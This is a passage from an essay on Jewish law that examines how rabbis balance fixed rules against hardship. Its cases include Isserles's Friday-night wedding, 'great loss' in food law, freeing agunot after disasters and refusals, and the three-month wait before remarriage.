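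Other remarks in the responsum make the wedding look less exceptional. Isserles reports that five or six weddings sometimes took place in Kraków on one Friday and went on into the night without protest. He asks what difference an hour or two after nightfall makes, since the Sabbath begins at dark whether or not anyone has said the prayers that welcome it. This is a good answer to neighbours who had kept quiet about the earlier weddings, but a weaker justification, because it might equally show that those weddings were wrong.

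He also put the ruling from his letter about one girl into his gloss on Karo's law against Sabbath weddings. There he says that the permission is not the accepted law but that people may rely on it in an emergency, because human dignity is great and sometimes the families cannot agree on the dowry until Friday night. Madlik's *A Sabbath Bride* (2016), the notes to a podcast on weddings, gives much the same statement in English. Karo's text already said that a Sabbath marriage, once performed, is valid. The gloss added the circumstances in which a rabbi might perform one.

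The exception thus became general, but it kept its conditions. The community also seems to have tried to prevent such cases. *The Weight of Human Dignity (Part 2)*, a lecture announcement by Goldman Barash, mentions a ban on Friday weddings in sixteenth-century Kraków. The ban probably came after the responsum, since Isserles describes such weddings as common. It would protect both the Sabbath and a bride in the orphan's position, because if the groom walks out earlier in the week, the families have time to settle the dispute before the Sabbath.

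### What counts as a great loss

Isserles's food rulings often depend on financial loss. The Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals lists great loss, along with human dignity and pressing circumstances, among the areas where a decisor has considerable freedom. Isserles thought he was using much less freedom than this suggests. He explains why in the introduction to *Torat ha-Hattat*, his book on forbidden foods. Abraham quotes the explanation at length in *A Look at Leniency and Stringency and at Halakhic Ruling*.

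Isserles writes that a reader might suspect him because he sometimes permits a food in a case of great loss, for a poor man, or for the honour of the Sabbath. He answers that in a case of need he permits only what the basic law permits, which is the principle that the commenter on Abraham's website recalled. A great loss is therefore only a reason not to impose an extra precaution.

For example, suppose that a cup of melted forbidden fat falls into thirty cups of kosher soup, and someone then pours it all into a vat holding another hundred cups. If the rule of sixty is applied only to the fat, there are 130 cups of soup to one of fat, and everything is permitted. But by Ashkenazi custom, a food that has absorbed a forbidden taste becomes forbidden itself. On that view, thirty-one forbidden cups went into the vat, and it would take 1,860 cups of other soup to cancel them.

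Isserles kept the custom, but when one liquid was mixed into another, he let people rely on the lenient count in a case of great loss, unless the problem was meat and milk. A cook may therefore serve the soup if losing the whole vat would be a great loss, but must pour it away if it is easy to replace.

No fixed sum makes a loss great. An authority quoted in Sefaria's *Individualized Halakha* leaves it to the decisor's judgment, according to the time and the person who bears the loss. Losing a vat of soup could be a disaster for a widow who sells it and a nuisance for a banker. Isserles cites Judah Mintz, an earlier rabbi in Italy, who wrote that a rich man on the eve of the Sabbath is equal to a poor man all year. A banker who brings his soup to the rabbi on a Friday afternoon is therefore treated like the widow, because he has no time to cook another meal for the Sabbath.

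Mintz advised rabbis to tell each person the reason for a permission, one that he is poor and another that it is for the honour of the Sabbath, so that they do not wonder why the rabbi sometimes forbids what he has permitted. This works well when neighbours repeat one another's answers, at least if they repeat the reason too. But it means telling the widow that she may eat the soup because she is poor. A rabbi concerned for her dignity might prefer to discuss it with her on a Friday, when he could give the Sabbath as the reason.

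Michael Abraham objects to the admired figure of the rabbi who sees that a woman is poor and so declares her chicken kosher despite a doubt about its status. Only she knows how hard the loss would be, he argues, so the rabbi should explain the opinions, the rules about doubt and what counts as pressing need, and let her decide. He makes an exception for someone too distressed to weigh the matter. His method respects her more than guessing at her finances does, but it also makes a hungry woman follow a legal explanation and leaves her to worry about whether she has sinned.

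He also doubts that Isserles's theory covers all leniency in hard times. Rav followed Rabbi Judah in forbidding people to handle certain objects on the Sabbath, yet he relied on Rabbi Simeon to let them move a Hanukkah lamp to hide it from persecutors. Under Isserles's theory, Rav must have agreed with Rabbi Simeon all along, but the Talmud says that he did not.

The wedding is an even closer counterexample. In his gloss on Karo's code, Isserles says that the accepted law forbids such a wedding and that people rely on the permission anyway. Perhaps he meant the theory only for food, where a mistake means eating something forbidden. Or perhaps dignity justifies leniency in a different way than financial loss does. A cook who serves the soup to avoid a great loss is following the basic law without a precaution that was added later, but a rabbi who performs an orphan's wedding on a Friday night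 to spare her disgrace is breaking a rule that still binds him and everyone else.

### One bride, or everyone in her position

Because dignity can override a binding rule, it matters how widely rabbis may use it. Washofsky observes in *The internet revolution and Jewish law* that the maxim would apply very widely if read literally, and that rabbis have traditionally tried to limit it. *The Oral Talmud Episode 60*, a Judaism Unbound podcast, discusses whether the rabbis were suppressing a dangerous idea or teaching people to handle it with care.

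In December 2006 the law committee of the Conservative movement, an American denomination that regards Jewish law as binding but open to development, approved a responsum that applied the maxim broadly. In *Homosexuality, Human Dignity and Halakhah*, Elliot Dorff, Daniel Nevins and Avram Reisner kept the ban on anal intercourse between men, which they took to be the Torah's own, and classed the bans on other same-sex sexual acts as rabbinic. They argued that human dignity overrode the rabbinic bans, because those bans condemned gay men and lesbians to lifelong celibacy. On the same day the committee approved a responsum by Joel Roth that upheld the traditional prohibitions, so each rabbi could choose between the two.

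Much of this reasoning follows Isserles closely, including the care to set aside only rabbinic prohibitions. Whether these bans are only rabbinic is open to dispute, however, because Maimonides thought that the Torah itself forbids lesser forms of intimacy with a forbidden partner. The emergency also differs. The orphan's emergency would have ended once she was married, and the rule against Sabbath weddings still bound everyone else. The 2006 permission is meant to last, and it leaves the rabbinic bans with little force over the people they would otherwise restrict.

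Daniel Sperber, an Orthodox rabbi and historian in Israel, made a similar argument about women reading from the Torah in synagogue. According to the Talmud, a woman may be one of the seven readers on the Sabbath, but the sages said that she should not read, because of the dignity of the congregation. Sperber argued that the dignity of the individual should prevail over that of the congregation where women feel humiliated by their exclusion and the congregation would not feel slighted by hearing them.

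Two Orthodox critics, Aryeh and Dov Frimer, replied that decisors may use human dignity to set aside a rabbinic rule on a particular occasion but not to abolish it. They added that the disgrace must come from the circumstances, not from the rule itself, since otherwise anyone who found a rabbinic law insulting could claim to be exempt.

This worry is serious, but the Talmud's own cases do not fit neatly with the claim about particular occasions. Priests could leap over coffins to see a king without asking each time. The rabbis also allow anyone to carry stones to the privy on the Sabbath for use as toilet paper, again because human dignity is great, and that permission is permanent. Still, these are standing exceptions to rules that otherwise apply, so a priest who was not on his way to see a king had to walk round the coffins.

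## Freeing women whose marriages cannot end

Isserles broke a rule so that a woman could marry, but rabbis have put far more work into freeing women from marriages they cannot leave. In Jewish law a marriage ends only when one spouse dies or the couple divorce. Encyclopedia Judaica's *Agunah* explains that the couple carry out the divorce themselves. A court can rule that they must divorce but cannot dissolve the marriage. The husband has to give his wife a bill of divorce, called a *get*, of his own free will. If he disappears, loses his mind or refuses, she becomes an *agunah*, a "tied" woman (plural *agunot*), and may not marry anyone else.

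If a woman is freed by mistake and her first husband comes back after she remarries, the law treats her as an adulteress, she must divorce both men, and any children of the second marriage are illegitimate, according to *Preventing an Agunah Crisis in the Wake of the World Trade Center* (Nathan, 2003). Such a child is a *mamzer*, who may not marry an ordinary Jew.

The law is easier on a man whose wife disappears, because only a rabbinic rule stops him from taking a second wife. Jachter (2011), in *The World Trade Center Agunot*, reports that several men whose wives were missing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 called the Beth Din of America, a leading Orthodox rabbinical court. The court followed an opinion that lets a husband remarry if there is adequate evidence that his wife was at the scene and most people in her position died, though the same evidence about a husband would not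 have freed his wife to remarry.

### Whose word the rabbis accept

The Torah requires two witnesses to establish a fact, but the rabbis let a woman remarry on the word of one witness that her husband had died. In Yevamot 88a (Sefaria), Rabbi Zeira explains that they could be lenient with her at the beginning because they are strict with her at the end, if her husband turns out to be alive. The editors ask why the rabbis did not drop both the strictness and the leniency, and answer that the rabbis wanted to help the deserted wife. The strictness gives her a strong reason to check the report before she remarries, since she may lose both husbands if it is false.

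This leniency grew out of a single case. According to Torah In Motion's *Yevamot 116*, the school of Hillel at first limited it to the situation in which the rabbis had allowed it. The school of Shammai replied that the situation was only an example, just as the Torah's laws about damage by an ox also cover other animals, and the school of Hillel accepted this. The people who generalised from Rav's ruling about the spades made the same kind of inference and were wrong.

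The Mishnah went on to admit hearsay and the testimony of women and slaves, whom a court would not normally hear. Jachter reports Maimonides' explanation that people seldom tell a lie that is likely to come out, and a husband who returns alive exposes the witness. But a neighbour who believes the man is dead may, out of kindness, falsely swear that he saw the body, so courts warn these witnesses more sternly than usual.

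The rabbis put particular trust in remarks that were not prepared for a court. They accepted a gentile's word if he mentioned the death in passing, but not if he came to obtain the wife's freedom. In the Soncino translation of *Yebamoth 121*, a man went about calling for anyone from the family of Hiwai, because Hiwai was dead, and Rav Joseph let Hiwai's wife remarry. Even children's talk about a funeral could free a widow, but the Gemara requires them to mention which rabbis or orators were there, because they might have buried an ant and given it the man's name.

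### Water without a visible end

The same passage deals with a man who falls into the water and does not come up. Rabbi Meir forbade his wife to remarry, whatever the kind of water. The sages forbade it only if the water had no visible end. Abaye explained that water has a visible end if a person standing at the edge can see all its boundaries. At a pond, someone who waits long enough knows that the man has drowned, but at a large lake the man may have come ashore out of sight.

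In the Gemara, Rabban Gamaliel saw a shipwreck and grieved for Rabbi Akiva, who was on board. Rabbi Akiva survived by holding on to a plank and bending his head to each wave, and he later sat down beside Rabban Gamaliel to discuss the law. Such stories show that men survive shipwrecks, but not how often. The Tosafot thought that a significant minority did, and that the rabbis therefore departed from the usual practice of relying on the majority, because a wife who remarried might be committing adultery.

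Rav Shila let the wife of a man lost in the swamp of Samki remarry. Rav wanted to place him under a ban, but Shmuel suggested questioning Shila first. Shila admitted that the swamp had no visible end. He had thought that still water counted as enclosed, and now saw that waves could have carried the man away. Rav was relieved that he had not punished an honest mistake, and quoted a verse from Proverbs about the safety of having many counsellors.

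In another case a man went around announcing that Hasa had drowned, and Rav Nahman exclaimed that the fish must have eaten him. Hasa's wife took this as permission and remarried, and nobody objected. Rav Ashi concluded that the rabbis forbid such a marriage beforehand but do not dissolve it afterwards. A gardener who asks about a grafted tree gets the same two answers. The ruling would not have protected Hasa's wife if he had come back alive.

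The Gemara also considers whether the wife of a famous scholar who fell into water might remarry at once, since people would have heard if he were alive. It answers that the same rule applies to great and ordinary men, so a ruling may depend on the kind of water but not on the man's rank.

Husbands lost at sea still present rabbis with hard cases. After the Israeli submarine Dakar disappeared, Shlomo Goren, then the army's chief rabbi, freed the wives of sixteen crewmen to remarry in June 1969. According to The Jewish Press, his evidence included a marker buoy that had washed up on a beach in the Gaza Strip, and he called the case the hardest he had ever faced.

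### Identifying the dead of 1973 and 2001

The Yom Kippur War of 1973 left nearly a thousand Israeli women with missing husbands. Ovadia Yosef, then Sephardic chief rabbi, headed a special court with the army's chief chaplain and his deputy. They examined a separate file for each man. At one stage they had settled 243 of 900 cases and, JTA reported, were leaving aside those that were still in doubt. By April 1976 no cases were left, according to JTA's *Aguna Status Dropped for Some 1000 War Widows* (1976). In one file the court had a ring from an unrecognisable body in Sinai, engraved with a woman's first name and a wedding date. It searched marriage registers until it found the couple, and the wife's ring had her husband's name in it.

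In Jachter's account of the 2001 cases, fifteen women came before rabbinical courts around New York, ten of them before the Beth Din of America. The court's director, Yona Reiss, and his assistants spent months collecting telephone, lift and subway records, as well as dental and DNA results. They also had to establish that each couple had been on good terms, since a man who wanted to leave his wife might have used the disaster to disappear.

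Some cases involved human remains. Under Karo's code, witnesses can identify a body by its face within three days of death. Otherwise the code requires a highly distinctive mark, which later authorities defined as one found in fewer than one person in a thousand. Zalman Nechemiah Goldberg, an Israeli decisor, held that DNA easily meets this standard because the chance of error is at most one in a billion. Shmuel Wosner and Nissim Karelitz, two other Israeli authorities, treated DNA as a middling mark that needs supporting evidence.

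The billion-to-one figure is the chance that two people's DNA will match. It leaves out the chance that a technician has mixed up two samples, which is surely much greater. Jachter (2003), in *The Beth Din of America’s Handling of the World Trade Center Agunot*, suspects that the stricter view comes from doubts about laboratories and about trusting reports from civil authorities. Mordechai Willig, one of the New York judges, visited the medical examiner's laboratory to see how it worked and came away convinced that errors there were extremely unlikely.

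In one New York case Nathan describes, rescuers found only a man's thigh, and the rabbis identified him by DNA from the bone. In a similar case in the Mishnah, people lowered a man into the sea and pulled up only a leg. If the leg included the part above the knee, his wife could remarry, because nobody could survive losing that much. Everyone there knew whose leg it was and asked whether he could have survived, but in New York the difficulty was identifying the man.

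Another man's trousers were found with his wallet in them, along with fragments of skin and bone. Karo did not accept belongings as identification, because the owner might have lent them. Other authorities accept belongings that people do not lend, and the court gave the trousers some weight as evidence. Goldberg added that men in an affluent society rarely borrow one another's trousers.

Where there were no remains, the court had to decide how similar the towers were to water without a visible end. The first plane destroyed the lifts and stairs of the North Tower from the ninety-second floor up, and there are no known survivors from those floors. One man had telephoned his wife after the impact to say he was leaving his office there. Ovadia Yosef, whom the New York judges consulted, accepted the call as proof of where he had been.

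Another man had called his wife at 8:20 to say he had arrived, twenty-six minutes before the plane hit the North Tower. Goldberg presumed that he was still there, much as people rely on an *eruv* that someone inspected before the Sabbath. The presumption would not have worked in the South Tower, because many people left it after the first plane struck the North Tower. Mendel Senderovic, a rabbi in Milwaukee, objected that a presumption cannot free a wife when even a majority cannot. He reached the same result by adding that most survivors would have contacted their families. The Gemara had rejected a similar argument about famous scholars, but after 2001 the argument applied to anyone who could use a telephone.

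The judges still had to show that anyone there must have died. The Talmud lets a witness testify that a man is dead if he fell into a burning furnace, and Yosef compared the upper floors to such a furnace. Under a less helpful rule, a woman who reports that her husband died in a collapsing building is not believed unless she buried him. Yosef and Gedalia Dov Schwartz, another of the New York judges, answered this with a responsum from the First World War, in which Abraham Isaac Kook freed the wife of a soldier who had been in a railway station. Artillery had brought down so much earth on the station that Kook thought nobody inside could have survived.

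For one husband there was no call or message. Reiss used the man's subway card, among other records, to show that through August and early September he had regularly reached his office a few minutes before the time of day when the attacks occurred. Earlier decisors had given some weight to a man's routine, but only alongside other evidence. DNA identified his remains before the judges had to depend on his routine.

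These differences explain why the court could not issue one ruling for all the wives of the missing. A general statement that men in the towers had died would have covered both the caller trapped above the ninety-second floor and a man who had stepped out for coffee. Broyde and Reiss, both of the Beth Din of America, recall that in the decades after the Holocaust, people everyone had thought dead turned up alive with new families.

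By custom, a rabbi also does not decide alone. Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, the nineteenth-century decisor, held that even the greatest rabbi should not free a woman in a difficult case until two other great rabbis agree. Jachter suggests that the custom may go back to the story of Shila and the swamp. In 2001 Schwartz and Willig obtained the agreement of Yosef and Goldberg, and Yosef advised them to wait until a year after the attacks. All the women in the 2001 cases were eventually free to remarry. Once a competent court has freed a woman, no other court should reopen her case, or she would need every rabbi in the world to approve.

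### A husband who refuses

No evidence of death can help a woman whose husband is alive and will not give her a *get*. Some men hold out for money or custody, and others want to keep control of their wives. In Israel, rabbinical courts have jurisdiction over Jewish divorce and can put heavy pressure on these men. *Releasing Israeli Agunot from the Chains of Marriage* (Library of Congress, 2017) lists bans on driving, leaving the country or holding a bank account, and imprisonment for up to ten years. A 2017 law lets the courts limit a prisoner's access to specially kosher food. Rabbis may also recommend that the community shun the husband, a method that Rabbenu Tam devised in the twelfth century. Some men still refuse, and leave the country or stay in prison.

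In a few cases a court can find that there was never a marriage to end. If a husband concealed a major defect before the wedding, such as impotence or serious mental illness, his wife agreed to the marriage under a false belief about him. Rabbis call this a marriage in error, and the woman can leave it without a *get*. In several responsa on such cases, Moshe Feinstein required that the defect already existed on the wedding day and that the wife did not know of it.

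Jachter (2015), in *The Tzefat Get of 5774*, describes a related case from British-ruled Palestine. A British soldier converted to Judaism, married a Jewish woman the same day and soon abandoned both her and the religion. Zvi Pesach Frank, a Jerusalem rabbi, freed her chiefly because the conversion was defective. It had taken place entirely in Hebrew, which the soldier did not understand, and he had not undertaken to keep the commandments. The rabbis Levin, Abraham and Bigman, in *Mavoi Satum*, considered a similar case in 2013–14. The husband had converted as a child, and he fled abroad the day after the wedding. Like Isserles in the orphan's case, the rabbis looked for several grounds at once, and they saw room to question the conversion, the wedding ceremony and the wife's consent to such a marriage.

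Emanuel Rackman, an American Orthodox rabbi, wanted to help many more women by this route. In 1997, according to *Freeing Agunot* (Aranoff, 2005), Rackman and an advocacy group published principles for freeing women from husbands who were abusers, criminals, adulterers or molesters. JTA reported that by 1998 the court he had founded with Moshe Morgenstern had granted about a hundred annulments and divorces. Major Orthodox organisations repudiated the court.

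Their legal objection was that a man who becomes cruel after the wedding had concealed nothing when he married. Broyde's *An Unsuccessful Defense of the Beit Din of Rabbi Emanuel Rackman* (reposted in 2022) reviews a book that defended such an extension and argues that even the responsa the book cites do not support it. A court could reply that the cruelty was in the man's character all along. But few women could prove that, and a court that presumed it could void almost any unhappy marriage.

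I find the practical objection harder to answer. Jachter, in *Unaccepted Proposals to Solve the Aguna Problem*, warned that nearly all Orthodox rabbis would regard these women's later children as *mamzerim*. An Orthodox matchmaking service refused to accept one woman's document from Morgenstern. Morgenstern claimed that a hundred rabbis were willing to perform the weddings. He also pointed to a woman he had freed after twenty-nine years, longer, he said, than a murderer spends in prison before parole. He was right that her position was cruel, but if other rabbis reject the ruling, she and her children suffer for it rather than the judges.

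### The Safed divorce

In March 2014 a rabbinical court in Safed, in northern Israel, freed a woman whose husband had been unconscious for seven years after a motorcycle accident. The judges had refused her earlier request, but this time they wrote a *get* (bill of divorce) on his behalf and defended it in a 93-page ruling.

The judges relied on a Talmudic principle that one may confer a benefit on a person without his knowledge. Divorce normally disadvantages a husband, so nobody may assume he wants it. But the judges argued that the state paid for this man's care and his wife could add nothing to it. They also argued that she would never have agreed to marry him had she foreseen his condition. They did not think this argument was strong enough to free her by itself, but they held that it put the marriage in doubt and so reduced whatever he gained from it. Freeing her, they said, would also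 earn him merit before God.

The Mishnah rules that a man who has lost his mind can never divorce. Uriel Lavi, who headed the court, answered that the sages of the Mishnah knew nothing of patients whom machines and modern nursing keep alive for years without awareness. Moshe Shternbuch, a prominent critic, thought the husband did benefit from a wife who visited him. Nobody can know what such a patient perceives, though she could presumably have kept visiting after a divorce. Shternbuch also feared that someone would use the ruling to write a *get* for a husband who refuses to give one. Lavi had stated that the ruling was not a precedent for such cases. His reasoning supports that limit, because one cannot confer a benefit on a man who rejects it, even for bad reasons. The ruling could help the wives of other comatose men, and the Hadassah-Brandeis Institute mentions a second, very similar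 case.

Chief Rabbi Yitzhak Yosef, Ovadia Yosef's son, opposed the ruling, and the Supreme Rabbinical Court planned to hear an appeal from someone with no connection to the case. Israel's High Court blocked the hearing in March 2017, partly because allowing such appeals would let anyone cast doubt on any divorce. The judges protected the woman but did not settle the dispute in Jewish law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Defeat for Chief Rabbi Yosef in High Court ruling*, Yosef had kept Lavi from being nominated to the higher court, and the campaigner who represented the woman expected other judges to take note.

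### Agreements made in advance

Prenuptial agreements avoid these disputes because they do not change the divorce itself. Berkley Center's *Women in Chains* describes the American version, in which a groom promises to support his wife at $150 a day, adjusted for inflation, from their separation until the marriage ends in Jewish law. A year's delay would cost him about $55,000. Reiss claims that the agreement has worked in every case, but couples who sign one may be less likely to have such a dispute anyway.

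Some rabbis worry that financial pressure makes a *get* involuntary and therefore invalid. The Union for Traditional Judaism reports this concern about an earlier approach, a clause in the marriage contract that a New York court enforced in 1983. The daily payment is less open to this objection because it takes the form of support, which a husband already owes his wife. The Rabbinical Council of America, an Orthodox body, called on its members to use such agreements. They don't help women who married without one or whose husbands are rich enough to ignore the payments.

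No general remedy has replaced the husband's consent. The larger change has been that Israeli courts order divorces more readily. Westreich and Radzyner (2020) found that judges no longer insist on strong proof of fault, which makes it easier and quicker, especially for women, to obtain a *get* from a spouse who refuses.

War has brought back the older problem of missing husbands. Ynet's *Rabbinical panel to address agunot cases amid war* reported on plans for the wives of missing men during the Gaza war that began in 2023. In *Israel's 'chained wives' are hidden victims of war* (October 2024), Omer called for soldiers to sign documents in advance to protect their wives. According to the Talmud, King David's soldiers did something similar, giving their wives conditional divorces before they went to fight, in case they did not return.

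## The three-month wait before remarriage: a rule without exceptions

A woman whose marriage has ended must wait three months before remarrying, even if a court has just freed her. The judges who freed the widows of 1973 and 2001 studied each missing husband's case separately, but the wait applies almost regardless of a woman's circumstances, even if she could not possibly be pregnant.

### Whose child it is

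The Mishnah in tractate Yevamot (available with a translation on Sefaria) requires a woman to wait three months after one marriage ends before she marries or becomes betrothed again. The rule covers widows, divorcees, and women whose earlier marriage never got beyond betrothal.

Hadran's *Yevamot 42* gives the Gemara's two explanations for the wait. Shmuel cites God's promise to Abraham to be a God "to you and your seed after you", and infers that God's presence rests on people whose descent is known. Rava worries that if a pregnant widow remarries quickly, everyone may take the baby for her second husband's son. The boy could then grow up and marry a daughter of the first husband without knowing that she is his half-sister.

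The wait is three months because the rabbis believed that a baby could survive if it was born in the seventh or ninth month of pregnancy, but not in the eighth. If a woman remarries after two months and gives birth seven months later, the child could be the first husband's, born at nine months, or the second husband's, born at seven. If she waits three months, a baby the first husband fathered will be born at nine months, six months after the new wedding, which is too early for it to be the second husband's.

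The Gemara discusses two alternatives that would let a woman remarry sooner. She could marry and have her body examined three months after the first marriage ended, but Rav Safra objects that this would shame her in front of her husband. Someone could instead watch how she walks to tell whether she is pregnant, but Rami bar Hama answers that a pregnant woman would disguise her walk so that her child would inherit from the new husband.

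### Women who cannot be pregnant

An early teaching in the same passage lists women to whom these concerns don't apply. One had been living at her father's house, and another had quarrelled with her husband. Some had husbands who were in prison, old or ill. Others had miscarried after the husband's death, or were barren, elderly or still children. Rabbi Judah let them marry immediately, but Rabbi Meir made them all wait three months.

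Rabbi Yohanan reportedly ruled leniently and then changed his mind. Rav Yosef thought that if he did change it, the reason was a tradition that the sages at Yavne had required all these women to wait. Later authorities followed Rabbi Meir. Karo's code, in Sefaria's *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 13*, sets the wait at ninety days and adds the wife of a eunuch to the list of women who must wait.

Decisors call this principle "no distinctions" (*lo plug*). A rabbinic decree of this kind covers everyone in the category, including people to whom its reason does not apply.

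One argument for a rule without exceptions is that people are bad judges of whether they are exempt. Rami bar Hama's pregnant woman knows she is pregnant and has a reason to hide it. Even an honest woman may be wrong about what qualifies as an exemption. Rabbi Judah would let a woman who had only been betrothed marry someone else at once, except in Judea, where betrothed couples used to spend time alone together. To apply his exemption, a rabbi would have to know the local custom and perhaps ask an embarrassing question.

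Exempting one woman from the wait can also lead others to skip it. Dafyomi.co.il's *Is Havchanah Required for One Who Cannot Be Pregnant?*, a set of study notes, includes a version of a ruling by Shmuel in which even a girl too young to conceive must wait, in case an adult woman then fails to. Neighbours who attend a wedding a week after a divorce may not know the reason for the exemption and may conclude that other women need not wait either.

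A uniform rule also protects privacy, because the date of a wedding then reveals nothing about the bride. If only barren women could marry within the three months, an early wedding would show that the bride was barren. If women whose betrothal had ended could marry early by swearing that they had never slept with the man, people would talk about any who waited.

### "Varying measures"

In the Talmud, a rabbi who proposes a rule that varies with each person's circumstances may face the objection that he has "given his words to varying measures". Ravitsky cites two examples, one of them in tractate Shabbat.

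On Friday afternoons a sexton blew a ram's horn six times to tell people to stop work and light their lamps. Rabbi Yosei son of Rabbi Hanina had heard that a person could still light a lamp after the sixth blast. He reasoned that the sexton may not carry the horn once the Sabbath begins, so the sages must have left him time to take it home. His colleagues replied that the deadline would then vary with how far each sexton lived from the place where he blew the horn. They said the sexton kept the horn in a secluded spot on the roof where he blew it, so he needed no extra time.

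Maimonides used the same phrase in his *Guide* (part 3, chapter 34). He writes that the Law aims at what is true in most cases and disregards rare ones, so some people will get no benefit from a commandment and may even be harmed by it. He compares this to nature, whose forces do good in general but still injure individuals. He contrasts the Law with medicine, where a doctor fits the treatment to the patient's condition at that moment. A law that changed with each person and period, he argues, would fall apart, and its words would depend on varying measures.

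This is consistent with his code, which compares a court to a doctor who amputates, because the court there is treating the whole people. But it means that someone harmed by a law cannot appeal to her own case alone. She has to show that the community is in danger or find a ground for leniency that the law already recognises, such as human dignity.

Some measures in Jewish law, such as "great loss", vary from person to person. But a family relies on "great loss" only after bringing its food to a rabbi, while the wait before remarriage has to work in towns where nobody consults one.

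### A negative pregnancy test

A reader of Din Online, a website where rabbis answer questions, argued that modern tests should make the wait unnecessary. He wrote that the Gemara had considered several ways to let a woman marry sooner and rejected them because she might cheat, but that it would surely have accepted an ultrasound. Din Online's *Woman waiting 3 months to remarry* (2021) replied that an ultrasound might well show that she is not pregnant, but that the decree covers every woman who has been married, including one who is sterile.

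The reader was right about the tests in the Gemara, which the rabbis rejected for practical reasons, but those proposals belong to the discussion of why the wait is three months. The list of women who cannot be pregnant raises a separate question, whether a woman must wait even when she is certainly not pregnant, and the accepted answer is that she must. A negative pregnancy test therefore does not exempt a divorcee of thirty, since Rabbi Meir required a widow of eighty to wait even though he knew she was not pregnant.

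The widow of eighty was a rare case, and she had to wait because most women needed the rule. But now almost any woman can find out within a few weeks whether she is pregnant, so the reason for the rule no longer applies to most of the people it binds. Maimonides' argument about rare cases doesn't cover this situation. The wait remains in force because of his other principle, that a later court generally cannot repeal an accepted rabbinic decree just because its reason has gone.

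Moshe Feinstein was equally strict about a woman who had lived apart from her husband for several years before the divorce. He told her to wait three months from the day of the divorce, according to *Getting remarried* (2011), a post on Learning Teshuvot, a blog that summarises responsa.

Daf Hashovua's *Yevamos Daf 42* describes a similar case in which a rabbi in Vilna ruled leniently. A woman there received a bill of divorce from her husband in America six months after the date on it. She had an offer of marriage and feared that the man would not wait. The Talmud records a dispute over whether the three months run from the writing of the document or from its delivery. Karo counts from the writing, because the document becomes invalid if the couple are alone together afterwards, while Isserles prefers to count from the delivery. The rabbi treated her situation as pressing circumstances and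 counted from the writing, so her wait had already ended. He gave weight to the long separation and to the likelihood that the wait is only rabbinic.

He applied the ninety-day rule to her but counted the days differently, relying on an opinion that Karo had already accepted. A ruling that she need not wait because her husband was in America would have contradicted the Talmud's example of the man in prison.

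### The convert who was in a hurry

Decisors have been more willing to accept proof from converts that the woman is not pregnant. The Gemara requires a married couple who convert together to separate for three months, to distinguish a child conceived before the conversion from one conceived after it. Millman's *Waiting before Re-Marriage* lists later exemptions. One authority did not require an elderly couple to separate. Feinstein exempted a woman who was menstruating when she converted, since she was certainly not pregnant. Some decisors also waived the wait where it would cause extreme difficulty.

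In a Hebrew article, the Israeli rabbi Moshe Lichtenstein explains why proof that a woman is not pregnant might count for a convert and not for a divorcee. He argues that the Talmud has two separate waits. A Jewish widow waits so that people can tell one husband's child from another's, and the sages extended this wait to women who cannot conceive. They never extended the convert's wait, which has a different purpose. His best evidence is a ruling in which Shmuel makes a young Jewish girl wait after a divorce but exempts a young convert. On his reading, the only question about an unmarried convert is whether she might be pregnant, and a negative pregnancy test settles it.

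He wrote about an actual case in which a woman had converted and wanted to marry an observant man she already knew. The couple wanted to settle in Israel quickly, but the rabbi who had converted her told them to wait three months. Karo's code supported the couple because its rule concerns converts who were married before. David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, required unmarried converts to wait as well, because he had seen how often unmarried slave women became pregnant. Moshe Lichtenstein thought that a test could satisfy both opinions without anyone having to judge how chaste the present generation was.

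The rabbi who had said no referred the question to a well-known decisor, who ordered a pregnancy test. The test was positive, which explained the hurry. Moshe Lichtenstein concedes at the end of the article that ibn Zimra's pessimistic estimate was correct.

This ending supports the test, which detected what the rule was meant to detect. It also supports the rabbis who distrust exemptions, because the couple gave a good and sympathetic reason for marrying quickly but left out the most important fact, and a rabbi who relied on his impression of them would have misjudged the case.

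### Where rabbis do distinguish

Some exceptions to the wait are as old as the decree. A man who remarries his former wife need not wait, because there is no second father to confuse with the first. In Talmudic law, a girl whose mother or brothers had married her off as a minor could leave the marriage by refusing it. She need not wait either, because the sages made the decree for divorcees and she needed no divorce. Anyone can check exceptions like these without asking about the woman's body or her private life.

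The decree also does not apply to some very unusual cases. The Mishnah discusses two men whose brides are swapped at the wedding. The women must stay apart from their husbands for three months in case they are pregnant, but those too young to conceive may return at once. The Gemara asks why the rabbis did not make the young ones wait as well. Rav Gidal answers that it was like an emergency ruling, and adds that brides are rarely swapped. Karo's code generalizes this, stating that the rabbis did not make the decree for uncommon cases.

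This seems to conflict with the treatment of the eighty-year-old widow, whose case is also uncommon. Perhaps the cases differ in what other people would learn from them. Widows of every age remarry, so a younger one could easily take the old woman's wedding as an example, but other women are unlikely to model their behaviour on a pair of swapped brides.

Rabbis also distinguish between cases once a man has broken the rule. Under Karo's code, a court excommunicates a man who betroths a woman within the ninety days, and some authorities make him divorce her. But if he runs away, the court leaves him alone, and Isserles quotes the opinion that "we advise him to flee". A man who is not a priest can take the woman back after the divorce, once the ninety days are over. A priest cannot, because he may not marry a divorced woman. For this reason, Isserles would not force a priest to divorce a woman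 he had betrothed by accident.

The decree on nursing mothers has proved more flexible. A man may not marry a woman who is pregnant with another man's child or nursing one until the child is twenty-four months old. The Gemara's concerns were that a new pregnancy might dry up her milk, that the new husband might not pay for eggs and milk as a substitute, and that she might be too embarrassed to sue her first husband's heirs. Karo's code applies the rule even if she has given the baby to a wet nurse or weaned it.

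In late 1983 Feinstein ruled that a young war widow whose baby had stopped nursing early could remarry, partly because a husband would give the children a stable home. He was more cautious about a divorcee whose former husband was unreliable about paying support. She could remarry when the child was eighteen months old, if she had secured its upkeep and felt an overwhelming need to marry. In 2010 Ovadia Yosef permitted such a marriage after the groom committed in writing to support the child. According to the blog Life in Israel (2010), he saw no need to extend the decree beyond its original purpose.

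These rulings come close to the method that the American Reform movement claims as its own. CCAR's *Marriage of a Pregnant Girl*, a Reform responsum, says that an Orthodox rabbi asks what the law is and follows it, while a liberal one asks what moral aim the law serves and whether something else would serve it better. Feinstein and Yosef clearly considered the decree's aim, but they exempted women one at a time, on conditions, and kept the decree in force for everyone else.

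Feinstein probably looks at the reason for one decree and not the other because the two waits differ in hardship, though this is not obvious. Moshe Lichtenstein points out that a couple needs about ninety days to book a hall, and Isserles lets them promise to marry in the meantime. A woman who has to wait two years may lose the man she plans to marry, and the child whom the decree protects may lose a stepfather.

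### Rules that bind when their reasons fail

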